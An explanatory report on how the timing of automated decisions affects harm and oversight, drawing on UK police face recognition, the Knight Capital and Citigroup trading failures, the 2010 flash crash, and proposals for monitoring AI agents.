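# Live and retrospective use of AI systems: how timing changes harm, correction and oversight

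## What live and retrospective use mean

An AI system is used live when its outputs, such as a match between two faces or a decision to remove a post, take effect within seconds or minutes, after a brief check or none. It is used retrospectively when someone runs it on stored material, or when its outputs wait for review before anyone acts on them.

Police use face recognition both live and retrospectively. Between October 2025 and March 2026, London's Metropolitan Police ran live face recognition on fixed cameras in the streets of Croydon, south London. Software compared the faces of people walking past with a watchlist of wanted or missing people and raised an alert when two faces looked enough alike. Staff monitored the cameras remotely while officers in the street made the stops, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. The Home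 Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) puts the number of arrests at 173. Retrospective use might begin with a doorbell camera's recording of a burglary. Weeks later, a detective may ask for a comparison between a still from the footage and the photographs that police take of people they arrest. The burglar has long since left, so nobody has to act on the result immediately, and the detective can spend days checking it.

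The British public seems to see the later search as safer than the street camera. *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* (Wilding and Dathan, 2026) cites polling in which retrospective searches were the most acceptable form of police face recognition. Whether they are safer depends on how much harm an error does before somebody stops it, how far anyone can undo that harm afterwards, and what oversight the system needs and when. The same questions apply to automated trading, content moderation and AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code, sending messages or making payments.

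### The three types of police face recognition

All police face recognition uses the same kind of comparison. Software finds a face in an image, turns its features into a numerical template, and scores that template's similarity to others in a database, as POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, explains in an April 2026 briefing. British police use this comparison in three ways.

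Live face recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera in a public place with those on a watchlist. When the software raises an alert, an officer at the scene decides how to respond, and needs reasonable grounds to make an arrest. The system automatically deletes the biometric data of passers-by who don't match, and the police destroy the watchlist after each operation. The Home Office factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) sets out these rules. Thirteen of the 43 forces in England and Wales had adopted live face recognition by March 2026.

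Retrospective face recognition starts from an image of an unknown person, which may come from CCTV, a phone, a dashcam, a video doorbell or social media. Police forces run more than 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial records. The system lists the most similar images, and a trained operator compares them with the original by eye. If the operator confirms a possible match, they pass it to the investigating officer, who should review it again and weigh it with the rest of the evidence.

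Operator-initiated face recognition is a phone app. An officer photographs someone and searches for a match while the person is still there, usually because the person will not give a name or the officer suspects the name is false. South Wales Police used it to identify a 15-year-old who refused to say who he was and who officers believed was missing. Merseyside Police has put the app on 125 officers' phones in one pilot area, and the Metropolitan Police has announced a six-month trial.

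The phone app is hard to place. POST calls it "near real-time". A policy document from Devon and Cornwall Police accepts that the search is immediate but treats the app as fundamentally different from live face recognition, because a person has chosen to submit one particular face. That difference matters a good deal for privacy, since a street camera scans everybody who walks past it. It has little to do with timing. An officer holding the phone can act on the result within a minute, so on timing the app belongs with live use, whatever the police call it. West Midlands Police has blurred the categories further. Wilding and Dathan report that the force takes images from officers' body-worn cameras and searches them "in real time", and that its ethics committee has discussed livestreaming from those cameras. (EU law has legal definitions of its own, which divide the field differently again.)

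### Three intervals behind the two words

"Live" and "retrospective" each describe several lengths of time at once: from capturing the data to producing the output, from the output to its effect in the world, and from that effect to when someone reviews it. A system can be quick in one of these and slow in the others.

The interval from capture to output lasts seconds on a street camera, while on stored footage it depends on how long the police take to run the search. That can be a short time. The Home Office describes a case in which several men forced their way into a vulnerable woman's home and one of them assaulted her. A retrospective search produced an identification within 10 minutes, and police arrested a man within 24 hours. A live alert can also concern an older crime. One helped the Metropolitan Police find a man wanted for offences that included an indecent assault in 2017.

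Prior review is a check made after a system gives its output and before that output takes effect. Live face recognition includes such a check, which the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, calls "adjudication" in *Terminology* (2022). An officer, helped by the system's operator where needed, assesses the alert and decides whether to approach the person. The officer has to allow for things that spoil a comparison, such as dim light, glare, a head covering or a face turned to the ground. If the officer can see that the system has matched two different people, the officer does not make the stop. The check is short because the person is walking away.

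A search of stored footage allows far more time for checking, and the rules require two people to do it, but the extra time does not guarantee that the check happens. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, describes a November 2026 report on retrospective face recognition by the police inspectorate for England and Wales. Some investigators did not know that a result was intelligence, a lead to follow up, and treated it as evidence. Some did not make enough further enquiries before acting, and in a small number of cases officers relied on the result so heavily that they took inappropriate action. The findings show that prior review can fail even when there is plenty of time for it, but not how often it does. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian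 man for burglary* describes one such failure. After a wrong match, police arrested a man named Choudhury over a burglary 100 miles away. Officers detained him even though he offered proof that he had been at meetings for his job in Southampton when the burglary took place.

The next interval runs from effect to review, and a check made during it is a later review. In a street stop, this review usually follows within minutes, because the officer is with the person and can ask who they are. The College of Policing has a separate term, "confirmed false alert", for an error found only at this stage. After an arrest based on a stored image, later review can come much later. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud after a face match. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank when someone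 presented the cheque. He alleges that the detective relied on the match alone, and in November 2026 a federal judge allowed his suit to go ahead, as reported in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

Outside policing, the intervals combine in other ways. A social media platform's software can score a post within a second of its upload, then hold it for a day until a moderator is free. The analysis is as fast as any on a street camera, but this counts as retrospective use because the output has no effect until a person reviews it.

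### Four arrangements of effect and review

For oversight, the order of effect and review matters more than the speed of the software. There are four basic arrangements:

- Prior review of every output. The Metropolitan Police describes its retrospective searches this way: whenever the system indicates a match, a person reviews it and decides whether it is one.
- Immediate effect with later review. A platform's software removes a post as soon as it classes the post as abusive, and a moderator looks at the removal if the author appeals.
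- Immediate effect within automatic limits. A trading program sends orders to an exchange faster than anyone could read them, while a separate control blocks any order above a set size or too far from the current price.
- Immediate effect with no review. An AI agent with access to a mailbox answers messages overnight, and nobody reads the log in the morning.

Officially, all three types of police face recognition have prior review. The Home Office maintains that face recognition is not automated decision-making because officers and trained operators always decide what to do with a suggested match. But the thoroughness of the review varies. Two people should check the result of a retrospective search. With the phone app, the officer who took the photograph also reads the result, while still dealing with the person photographed. If an investigator takes a match as proof, the arrest in practice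 comes before the real review, which falls to a custody sergeant, a prosecutor or a defence lawyer. A risk assessment that records only the official procedure will not show this late review.

Oversight varies less in trading than in moderation. In high-speed trading, no one can approve each order, so firms rely on automatic limits and on people who watch the totals. Slower trading software may only suggest orders for a trader to approve, which is a form of prior review. In moderation, a small forum may hold every post for approval, while a large platform publishes nearly everything immediately and reviews what users or software flag. One platform can also use different arrangements for different kinds of content.

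AI agents can work under any of the four, and whoever sets the agent up chooses which. That person can require approval for each payment, set a spending cap, or let the agent run. Partnership on AI is a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups. Its paper *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* argues for automated monitoring that flags anomalies as an agent works and either halts the agent or brings in a person. The coalition wants checks before an action, during it, and across the steps of a task, arguing that no single control catches every fault. A sequence of steps can go wrong even if each step would look harmless to someone approving it on its own.

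Partnership on AI acknowledges that agents are already expensive to run and that so much monitoring can add comparable costs. It also acknowledges that a badly tuned monitor may give people too many warnings to handle, or miss important failures. A company with thousands of agents will therefore be tempted to check selectively. Partnership on AI would put the strongest checks where the stakes are high, where the agent has wide powers, or where nobody can reverse the action.

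### Thresholds, errors and base rates

Reviewers see only what a system flags, and most systems use a threshold to determine what to flag. A threshold is the similarity or confidence score above which a system reports a match or takes an action. Some live police systems use a threshold of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to POST. At that setting, the system issues an alert for a passer-by whose face scores 0.63 against a watchlist photograph, but not for one who scores 0.57.

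The system can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a match with the wrong person or, in other fields, the removal of a harmless post or the blocking of a legitimate payment. A false negative is a missed match, as when a wanted person walks past without triggering an alert. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, so operators have to trade one against the other unless they can get better software or better images.

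How far to trust an alert also depends on the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is among all the cases the system examines. The College of Policing explains its accuracy measures with an imaginary system that raises a correct alert for 9 out of every 10 people on the watchlist who pass the camera, and a false alert for 1 in every 1,000 people who pass. The table applies these rates to an illustrative crowd of 10,000 people, first with 10 of them on the watchlist and then with 100.

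| | 10 people on the watchlist | 100 people on the watchlist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 9 | 90 |
| Missed people (false negatives) | 1 | 10 |
| False alerts (false positives) | about 10 | about 10 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | about 47% | about 90% |

The software and the threshold are the same in both columns. With 10 wanted people in the crowd, an officer who trusts every alert will stop the wrong person slightly more often than the right one. With 100, the officer will be right nine times in ten.

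In a retrospective search, the base rate is instead the share of searches in which the person in the footage is in the database. If the police have never photographed the burglar, every image on the list of most similar faces belongs to somebody else, however strong the resemblance. A search of custody photographs can also only point to people whom the police have arrested before, rightly or wrongly, whereas a street camera can produce a false alert for anyone who walks past. Choudhury's photograph was on file because of an earlier wrongful arrest in 2021, when he had been the victim of an attack and police released him without further action. The inspectorate also found that police had kept custody images they should have deleted, which exposes more people to false matches.

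## How harm builds up before a fault is stopped

An error rate is the share of a system's outputs that are wrong. The harm those outputs do in total also depends on how fast the system acts, what each wrong action costs and how long the fault lasts. A rough estimate multiplies the four:

loss ≈ actions per minute × share of actions that are wrong × harm per wrong action × exposure time in minutes

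Exposure time runs from a fault's first wrong effect until a person or an automatic control stops the system. It includes the time needed to detect the fault, decide what to do and carry out the decision.

If an online shop's software pays 200 refunds a minute and a fault makes 5% of them too large, by $30 on average, the shop loses $300 a minute. The total loss is $3,000 if staff stop the software after ten minutes, but $864,000 if the fault begins on a Friday evening and nobody looks for 48 hours. The software, the error rate and the average cost of each error are the same in both cases.

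Harm does not always build up this way in live use. The College of Policing gives an illustrative rate of one false alert per 1,000 passers-by. At that rate, a street camera that 2,000 people pass each hour gives officers two false alerts an hour, and they can deal with the first before the second arrives. Nearly all the harm then depends on what happens to each person they stop.

Harm can also build up in retrospective use. If a software update made searches of the Police National Database less accurate and nobody noticed for six months, the fault would affect about 150,000 searches at the current rate. Operators would have time to check each result, but by checking them one at a time they might never see that the errors had a common cause.

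### Repeated faults and scattered errors

The formula treats every wrong action as equally harmful. That is a fair approximation when errors are independent, but it can badly understate the harm when one fault repeats.

Suppose a trading program makes 4 million errors of $1 each. If each error is equally likely to be too high or too low, most of them cancel out, and the typical net error is about $2,000, the square root of 4 million. If a single bug pushes every error in the same direction, the net error is $4 million.

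Repetition can also make each error more harmful. A firm that mistakenly buys a share once pays roughly the market price, but a firm that repeats the mistake 10,000 times drives up the price it pays. Checking each action separately gives little protection, because if the first wrong order is small enough to pass a size limit, the identical orders that follow will pass too. Repeated faults are easier to deal with than scattered errors in one way, because they leave a pattern and a single correction stops them all.

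### Process safety time

In functional safety, engineers who design automatic shutdowns for chemical plants plan protection around the process safety time, which is the time between a fault and the accident it will cause if nothing intervenes. If a reactor's cooling fails and the pressure will burst the vessel after eight minutes, a sensor has to detect the problem and a valve has to relieve the pressure within those eight minutes, preferably with a wide margin. An operator who needs ten minutes to notice an alarm, find the cause and act cannot prevent the accident.

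A firm can estimate process safety time before anything goes wrong, whereas exposure time is how long a real incident lasted. In trading, no single event such as an explosion marks the end of the process safety time, so the firm has to choose a loss that it cannot accept and divide it by the rate at which a fault could lose money. If the limit is $20 million and a fault could cost $10 million a minute, the firm has two minutes to stop it, so a plan that relies on a meeting to make that decision will not work.

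### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital lost roughly $10 million a minute. It was one of the largest US market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell shares throughout the day, and it accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The fullest account of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US share trading. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

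The fault was in a conventional program that followed fixed rules to split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and send them to exchanges. Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, and had not tested the function again.

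From 27 July 2012, Knight installed the new code on its eight servers in stages. A technician missed one of them, and no second technician checked the work. When the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously because it received no signal that the parent orders were complete.

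In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 parent orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion more than it held. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

In terms of the formula, Knight's system made about 89,000 trades a minute for 45 minutes, nearly all of them wrong, at an average cost of $115 each. The $115 is the loss divided by the number of trades, so the case does not test the formula. If the loss had grown evenly, stopping after one minute would have limited it to about $10 million, and stopping after five seconds to less than $1 million. The actual loss did not grow evenly, because it depended on how prices moved and on what Knight could get for the shares afterwards.

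Knight could have avoided the loss altogether, because the fault was visible for almost an hour and a half before it cost any money. From about 8:01, some orders for pre-market trading produced automatic emails with the error message "Power Peg disabled". Knight's systems sent 97 of these to a group of staff before 9:30. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

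Knight's senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in one account when the market opened. But that account held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limits, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff therefore spent most of the 45 minutes working out what was wrong while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This made things worse, because new orders then switched on Power Peg on those servers too.

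The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an automatic limit would have taken effect within the first second.

Very little of this could be reversed. The New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 148 stocks and canceled some trades in six, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big losses from trading glitch send Knight Capital shares plunging*. One of the six was Wizzard Software, whose price had risen from $3.50 to more than $14, according to the trade magazine The TRADE. All other trades stood, including those other investors had made at prices distorted by Knight's orders. Wagner (2012), in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*, reports that Knight also took a $143 million charge for damage to its brand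 and competitive position. An estimate based on the number of bad trades would not include that cost.

### Trading safeguards in order of speed

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its market access rule. That rule is one of several for stopping trading faults. The main European one is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, which the UK kept after leaving the EU. The table lists the main safeguards from fastest to slowest.

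| Safeguard | When it acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits | Before an order leaves the firm | US rule: order by order or over "a short period of time", with no figure in seconds |
| Throttles | After a set number of messages or repeated trades | The firm chooses the number; under RTS 6 a strategy that exceeds its limit stays off until a designated person restarts it |
| Real-time alerts | Once unusual trading has begun | RTS 6: within five seconds |
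| Kill switch | When someone decides to use it | RTS 6: the firm must be able to cancel its open orders "immediately" |
| Market-wide pause | When prices fall far enough | US exchanges: 15 minutes after a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 index before 3:25 pm; the rest of the day after a fall of 20% |
| Trade cancellation | After the trade | US exchanges: a firm normally has 30 minutes to ask for a review |
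| Later surveillance | After the day's trading | RTS 6: alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by its end if the process is partly manual |

Pre-trade limits are the only safeguard that can keep exposure time at zero, because a blocked order has no effect. The market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), requires brokers to reject orders that would exceed a pre-set credit or capital limit, orders with an abnormal price or size, and apparent duplicates. RTS 6 requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages.

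Such limits miss orders that look normal one at a time. Knight had a cap on how far an order's price could be from the best price in the market, but the cap did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as all 212 had. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, now expects firms to add up the child orders as they go out and compare the total with the parent order to prevent loops (*Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, 2026). That check would probably have stopped Knight's faulty server almost at once.

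A limit also has to be low enough to reduce harm. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, still finds firms that set limits at unreasonable levels for their business, according to its *Market Access Rule*. Others have no proper procedure for ensuring that a limit returns to its old level after a temporary increase.

Throttles limit how many messages a system can send, or how many times it can apply the same strategy, without anyone having to judge whether a particular order is wrong. They are much less effective against a few enormous orders than against many repeated ones. They can also miss a fault whose messages are spread over several connections, and FINRA has found that some firms do not add up a customer's messages across all of them.

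RTS 6 allows up to five seconds to produce a real-time alert. Knight's system made about 7,400 trades every five seconds on average. The rule then requires a process for acting "as soon as possible" but sets no time limit, so how long the exposure lasts depends on whether someone with the authority to act reads the alert.

A kill switch shortens only the last part of exposure time. It works quickly, but only after someone decides to use it. It cancels only orders that have not yet become trades, so the firm keeps any shares it has already bought. RTS 6 also requires firms to know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order, so that they can switch off one part of their trading without stopping the rest. Knight's staff did not get that information quickly enough.

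Trading pauses take the decision to stop away from the firm. Alongside the market-wide pause, US exchanges stop trading in a single share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds. An earlier version of the single-share pause was in force in 2012. CMS's *SEC* (2012), a law firm's news note, quotes Mary Schapiro, then head of the SEC, as saying that such pauses had helped to limit the impact of Knight's failure. But because price movements trigger these pauses, they won't stop a fault that loses money steadily without moving the market far.

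The rules on cancelling trades are narrow because the other party to a trade may already have sold the shares on. Nasdaq's rule covers trades at prices "substantially inconsistent with the market price at the time of execution", as Treasury & Risk's *Nasdaq Cancels Some Trades* (2012) reports. A firm that accidentally buys a million shares at a reasonable price therefore can't have the purchase cancelled under that rule just because it was a mistake.

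Surveillance after the fact is too late to limit the harm from this kind of fault. Under RTS 6, its main purpose is to detect market manipulation, which may show up only when someone replays a whole day's orders and compares them with other trading.

### Citigroup's basket order, 2 May 2022

Citigroup had most of these safeguards on 2 May 2022, when a trader in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the one for their value, and the order system created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. UK regulators fined the bank nearly £62 million in total over the incident and the weak controls behind it. Most of what follows comes from the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024).

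| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created the basket | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks cancelled orders that were too large | 58 | $248bn |
| The trading system refused orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
| Automatic controls suspended orders after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163bn |
| Orders remained free to trade until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6bn |

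By value, the controls stopped all but a small part of the basket, but the bank still sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times what the trader had intended, and lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes. The share of an error that a control catches can be a misleading measure of safety, because when an order is thousands of times too large, a fraction of 1% of it is still enough to move a market.

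A hard block is a limit that a trader cannot override. Citigroup's London system had a $2 billion hard block on each order in a basket, but none on the basket as a whole. The equivalent desk in New York had used a hard block on whole baskets since 2013, and the limit was $4 billion in 2022. The FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have cancelled the entire basket before any shares were traded.

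The other limits were soft blocks, which a trader can override. Together with the hard blocks, they produced 711 warnings in a single window that showed only the first 18 lines. The trader overrode the soft blocks without scrolling down. A second window then showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The trader went ahead partly because a data feed was unavailable. The one figure the trader had checked should have shown the value of the basket, but without the feed it showed minus 58 million, which looked like the intended sale.

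According to the notice, trading began at about 8:56:40. At 9:07 the trader looked at another screen, saw a rapidly growing negative position in European shares and realised that something was wrong. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 9:10:30. The exposure time therefore consisted of more than ten minutes to detect the problem and about three and a half minutes to find and cancel the order.

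Other teams were supposed to notice sooner. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk, which received 284 alerts about unusually large orders within six seconds but did not escalate them. When the market fell, that desk called round the bank and read newswires to find out why. A separate risk team's monitoring system filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). That team emailed about the matter at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when nobody had replied.

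Citigroup probably avoided a far larger loss because the program that placed the orders was slow. It was designed to spread them over the rest of the day, so it sold only about $100 million a minute over nearly 14 minutes. Reducing the number of actions per minute gives people more time to find a fault before it does as much harm. But the bank had weakened one of its controls. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, it raised the price movement that would suspend an order from 5% to 15%, and it did not review the change until after the incident.

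### Controls since 2022, and AI trading signals

The UK evidence since then is fairly encouraging. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money and found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten. Many ran the controls on internal servers, so an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm. Most of the weaknesses were in how firms managed their controls. In some cases nobody clearly owned them, compliance staff did not understand them well, or tests covered too few market conditions. The FCA later disclosed in its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had required formal attestations from two of the firms.

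These findings are limited because the review relied on the firms' own assessments, together with supporting documents, a data request and meetings. It shows that firms have controls and can describe them. Citigroup could have described many of its controls too, but they still failed because a limit was missing, a setting was outdated and nobody acted on alerts. The Prudential Regulation Authority criticised the bank for testing its systems one at a time and never following a trade through all of them.

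ESMA had looked at pre-trade controls across the EU in 2024, after a flash crash in the Nordic markets in 2022. ESMA does not name Citigroup, whose mistaken orders included sales in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. Most firms had such controls, but practice varied and was not always robust. In its 2026 briefing, ESMA therefore does not count a control as a hard block if a trader or trading desk can override it. For soft blocks, it recommends that traders should have to take an active step to get past a warning, such as retyping the order details. It also wants repeated warnings to alert the staff who monitor trading. Both soft-block measures would have been useful in London in 2022, though the briefing is not binding.

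The briefing also covers firms that now use deep learning, reinforcement learning or generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional software turns into orders, often with no human involved. ESMA tells firms to consider the full range of signals a system might produce when they set their limits. It also warns that small adjustments to a model can add up to a major, untested change. The briefing gives no figures for how common AI signals are or how often they go wrong, so there is little basis for saying whether they have made trading faults more or less frequent.

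Many of the older safeguards should work whatever produces the order. A limit on the total value of a basket, for example, applies to a neural network's mistake as well as a trader's typing error. Pre-trade limits are less useful when an AI system's orders all look reasonable in size and price but rest on a bad judgement, because the limits do not test whether a trade is wise. If several firms relied on similar models, they could all make the same misjudgement at once, and each firm's controls would cover only its own share of the selling.

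### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Separate systems can do great harm together even when each follows its instructions. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost nearly $1 trillion in value within minutes, according to Arab News' *Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market*, and soon regained most of it.

In a joint report that September, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US futures regulator, traced the crash to a large investor's decision to sell about $4.1 billion of S&P 500 futures when traders were already nervous. The investor's program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. High-frequency trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them on, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts,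 while their combined holdings rose by only about 200.

Then the futures exchange's automatic control stopped trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price of the futures began to recover.

By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many trading firms' systems had paused automatically because prices were moving so fast, and few genuine offers to buy remained, so sell orders went through at whatever price was left. Boston Beer fell from $56 to as little as one cent and closed at $55.82, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Clearly erroneous' trades to be canceled after some stocks dive to pennies* (2010). Exchanges cancelled trades from a 20-minute period only if the price was at least 60% away from the last price before that period, so a sale at half the earlier price was not cancelled.

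The operator of the futures exchange disputed the emphasis on a single seller, and researchers still argue over the cause. But the official account shows a gap in the accumulation formula. If each firm had calculated the share of its own actions that were wrong, the answer might have been close to zero. The selling program did what its user had asked, and a firm that stopped trading in a chaotic market was protecting itself. The harm came from how the systems responded to one another. Only a control covering the whole market could interrupt that, which is the best argument for market-wide pauses as well as limits inside each firm.

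### When stopping does harm

The crash also supports the objection that an automatic stop can be sensible for one firm but pass the harm on to everyone else. If many firms have similar stops, a sharp fall can make all of those firms withdraw at once, when other people most need someone to trade with. The FCA describes algorithmic firms as a major source of liquidity, meaning they make it easier to buy or sell without moving the price.

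Stops can also cause losses inside a firm. In May 2018, a Citigroup client wanted to move 3.5 million shares from another bank, which required a purchase and a matching sale at the same closing price. The exchange had a limit of €20 million per order and rejected both. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, staff saw that the purchase had failed, split it in two and got the first part through. They did not see the alert about the sale until the closing auction was over. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and the bank lost $2.7 million. The exchange's limit had worked as intended. A kill switch can cause similar losses if it cancels orders that offset a firm's risk.

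Market-wide pauses have a mixed record. In January 2016, China introduced rules that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on the first day of trading and again three days later, and the authorities suspended the rules that week. One explanation is that investors hurried to sell before a pause could lock them in. In March 2020, US share prices fell far enough to trigger the 7% pause on four days. Trading resumed each time, and prices did not fall to the 13% limit. China's two thresholds were very close together, which may account for some of the difference, but two episodes in such different markets are not enough to confirm this.

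The objection rules out crude stops, but it does not show that firms should wait until they understand a fault. Suppose an alarm has a one in ten chance of being real, checking it takes five minutes, and a real fault costs $10 million a minute. Waiting then costs $5 million on average. Stopping at once is better unless a needless stop would cost the firm more than about $5.6 million. This leaves out the cost to other traders, which could favour either choice. For a slow fault, or a system that many others depend on, the same calculation may favour waiting.

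Firms can also make stops less disruptive. RTS 6 requires them to be able to shut down a trading system without creating disorderly conditions, and to have arrangements for managing the remaining orders and positions. ESMA notes that a real-time alert can lead to action against one algorithm in one market without ending all of a firm's trading. Firms have to make these choices in advance. Knight had no procedures for when staff should disconnect a malfunctioning system, and its staff tried to repair the system while it was still trading.

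## Error rates in live face scanning and later face searches

The error rate for face recognition depends on whether the police divide the number of errors by the number of people who walked past a camera, the number of alerts the system raised or the number of searches an operator ran. The number of errors also depends on how many faces the software compares, and searching a national database involves far more comparisons than checking a passer-by against a watchlist.

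### From image to alert or candidate list

According to Big Brother Watch, a UK group that campaigns against live face scanning, a live system makes a template of every face it detects in a video feed and scores it against the watchlist. If the best match scores above the threshold, officers receive an alert with only that watchlist entry.

A retrospective search starts when an operator submits a single image. The software looks for the face and eyes, and if it can't find the eyes, the operator can mark them by hand. The operator then sees a ranked list of candidates, limited by a maximum length and, optionally, a threshold. Without a threshold, the list is always full, even when the person is not in the database.

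Each product has its own scoring scale. The Metropolitan Police usually sets its live system at 0.64, while Essex Police sets another company's system at 55. Neither number can be used to interpret a score of 0.8 on the Police National Database.

### Faces scanned times faces searched

The software compares every face it is given with every face it holds, so the opportunities for a false match multiply:

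expected false matches ≈ faces scanned × faces searched × chance that images of two different people score above the threshold

The table shows the calculated number of comparisons for one day of live use and one month of retrospective use. The live figures come from the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) and cover Wood Green in north London on 18 March 2026. The retrospective figures come from the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the Police National Database. The *Summary* puts the number of custody images at about 19 million, more than the 16.5 million facial records in other official figures.

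| | Wood Green, one day | Police National Database, one month |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned or searched for | 31,360 | about 25,000 |
| Faces on the watchlist or in the database | 17,338 | about 19 million |
| Comparisons | about 544 million | about 475 billion |

The month of searches involves about 870 times as many comparisons as the scanning in Wood Green, although it starts with fewer faces. If the chance of a false match were one in a billion for each comparison, the police could expect about 0.5 false matches in Wood Green and 475 in the month of searches. A full year of the Metropolitan Police's street scanning, at about three million faces and 17,000 watchlist entries, involves a ninth as many comparisons as one month of database searches.

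For live use, a shorter watchlist reduces false alerts in proportion. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, applied this rule in its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a test of the software that Essex Police uses. With 18,000 images on the watchlist, the National Physical Laboratory put the false alert rate at 1 in 5,700 passers-by. With 1,800 images, it was 1 in 57,000. A crowd the size of Wood Green's would produce five or six false alerts with the longer list and probably one or none with the shorter. (The laboratory scaled both figures down from a run with 180,000 images, so they illustrate the rule but do not test it.)

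The system found 89% of the listed people in both cases. A force that removes low-priority names from its watchlist can therefore expect fewer false alerts without missing more of the people who remain on it. London's watchlists mostly held between 17,000 and 18,700 images in 2026. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) records watchlist sizes from about 2,700 to 9,400.

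The multiplication gives only a rough estimate, because the chance of a false match varies between pairs of faces. Some people look more alike than others, and software can be worse at telling apart people within some groups. Police can also use a stricter threshold to offset the extra false matches from a large database.

### What the live figures show

Between September 2024 and September 2025, the Metropolitan Police's live cameras scanned 3,147,436 faces and raised 2,077 alerts, of which the force counted 10 as false. In *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), the force advertised a false alert rate of 0.0003%, which is the number of false alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. As a share of alerts, the rate was 0.48%.

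Both percentages are correct. A passer-by who was not on the watchlist had about a 1 in 315,000 chance of triggering a false alert, while about 1 in 208 alerts was wrong. An officer deciding whether to stop somebody after an alert needs the 1 in 208 figure.

The two can diverge much further, as these live deployments show.

| | Faces | Alerts | False alerts | Share of faces | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
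| Oxford Circus, February 2020 | 8,600 | 8 | 7 | 0.081% | 87.5% |
| Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | 3,147,436 | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.48% |
| Croydon fixed cameras, October 2025 to March 2026 | over 470,000 | not given | 1 | 0.0002% | not given |
| British Transport Police trial, to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

The British Transport Police's false alert rate per face scanned was as good as the Metropolitan Police's. But its trial at London railway stations had produced no correct alerts, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). A system can have a very low false alert rate without finding anyone. Police Professional's *BTP expands facial recognition trial to Underground* (2026) reports that the force nevertheless took the trial into Underground stations in August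 and extended it to November.

The Oxford Circus figures, which Big Brother Watch uses to make the same point, would meet the current national expectation of fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces. That standard limits the risk to passers-by but does not ensure that most alerts are correct.

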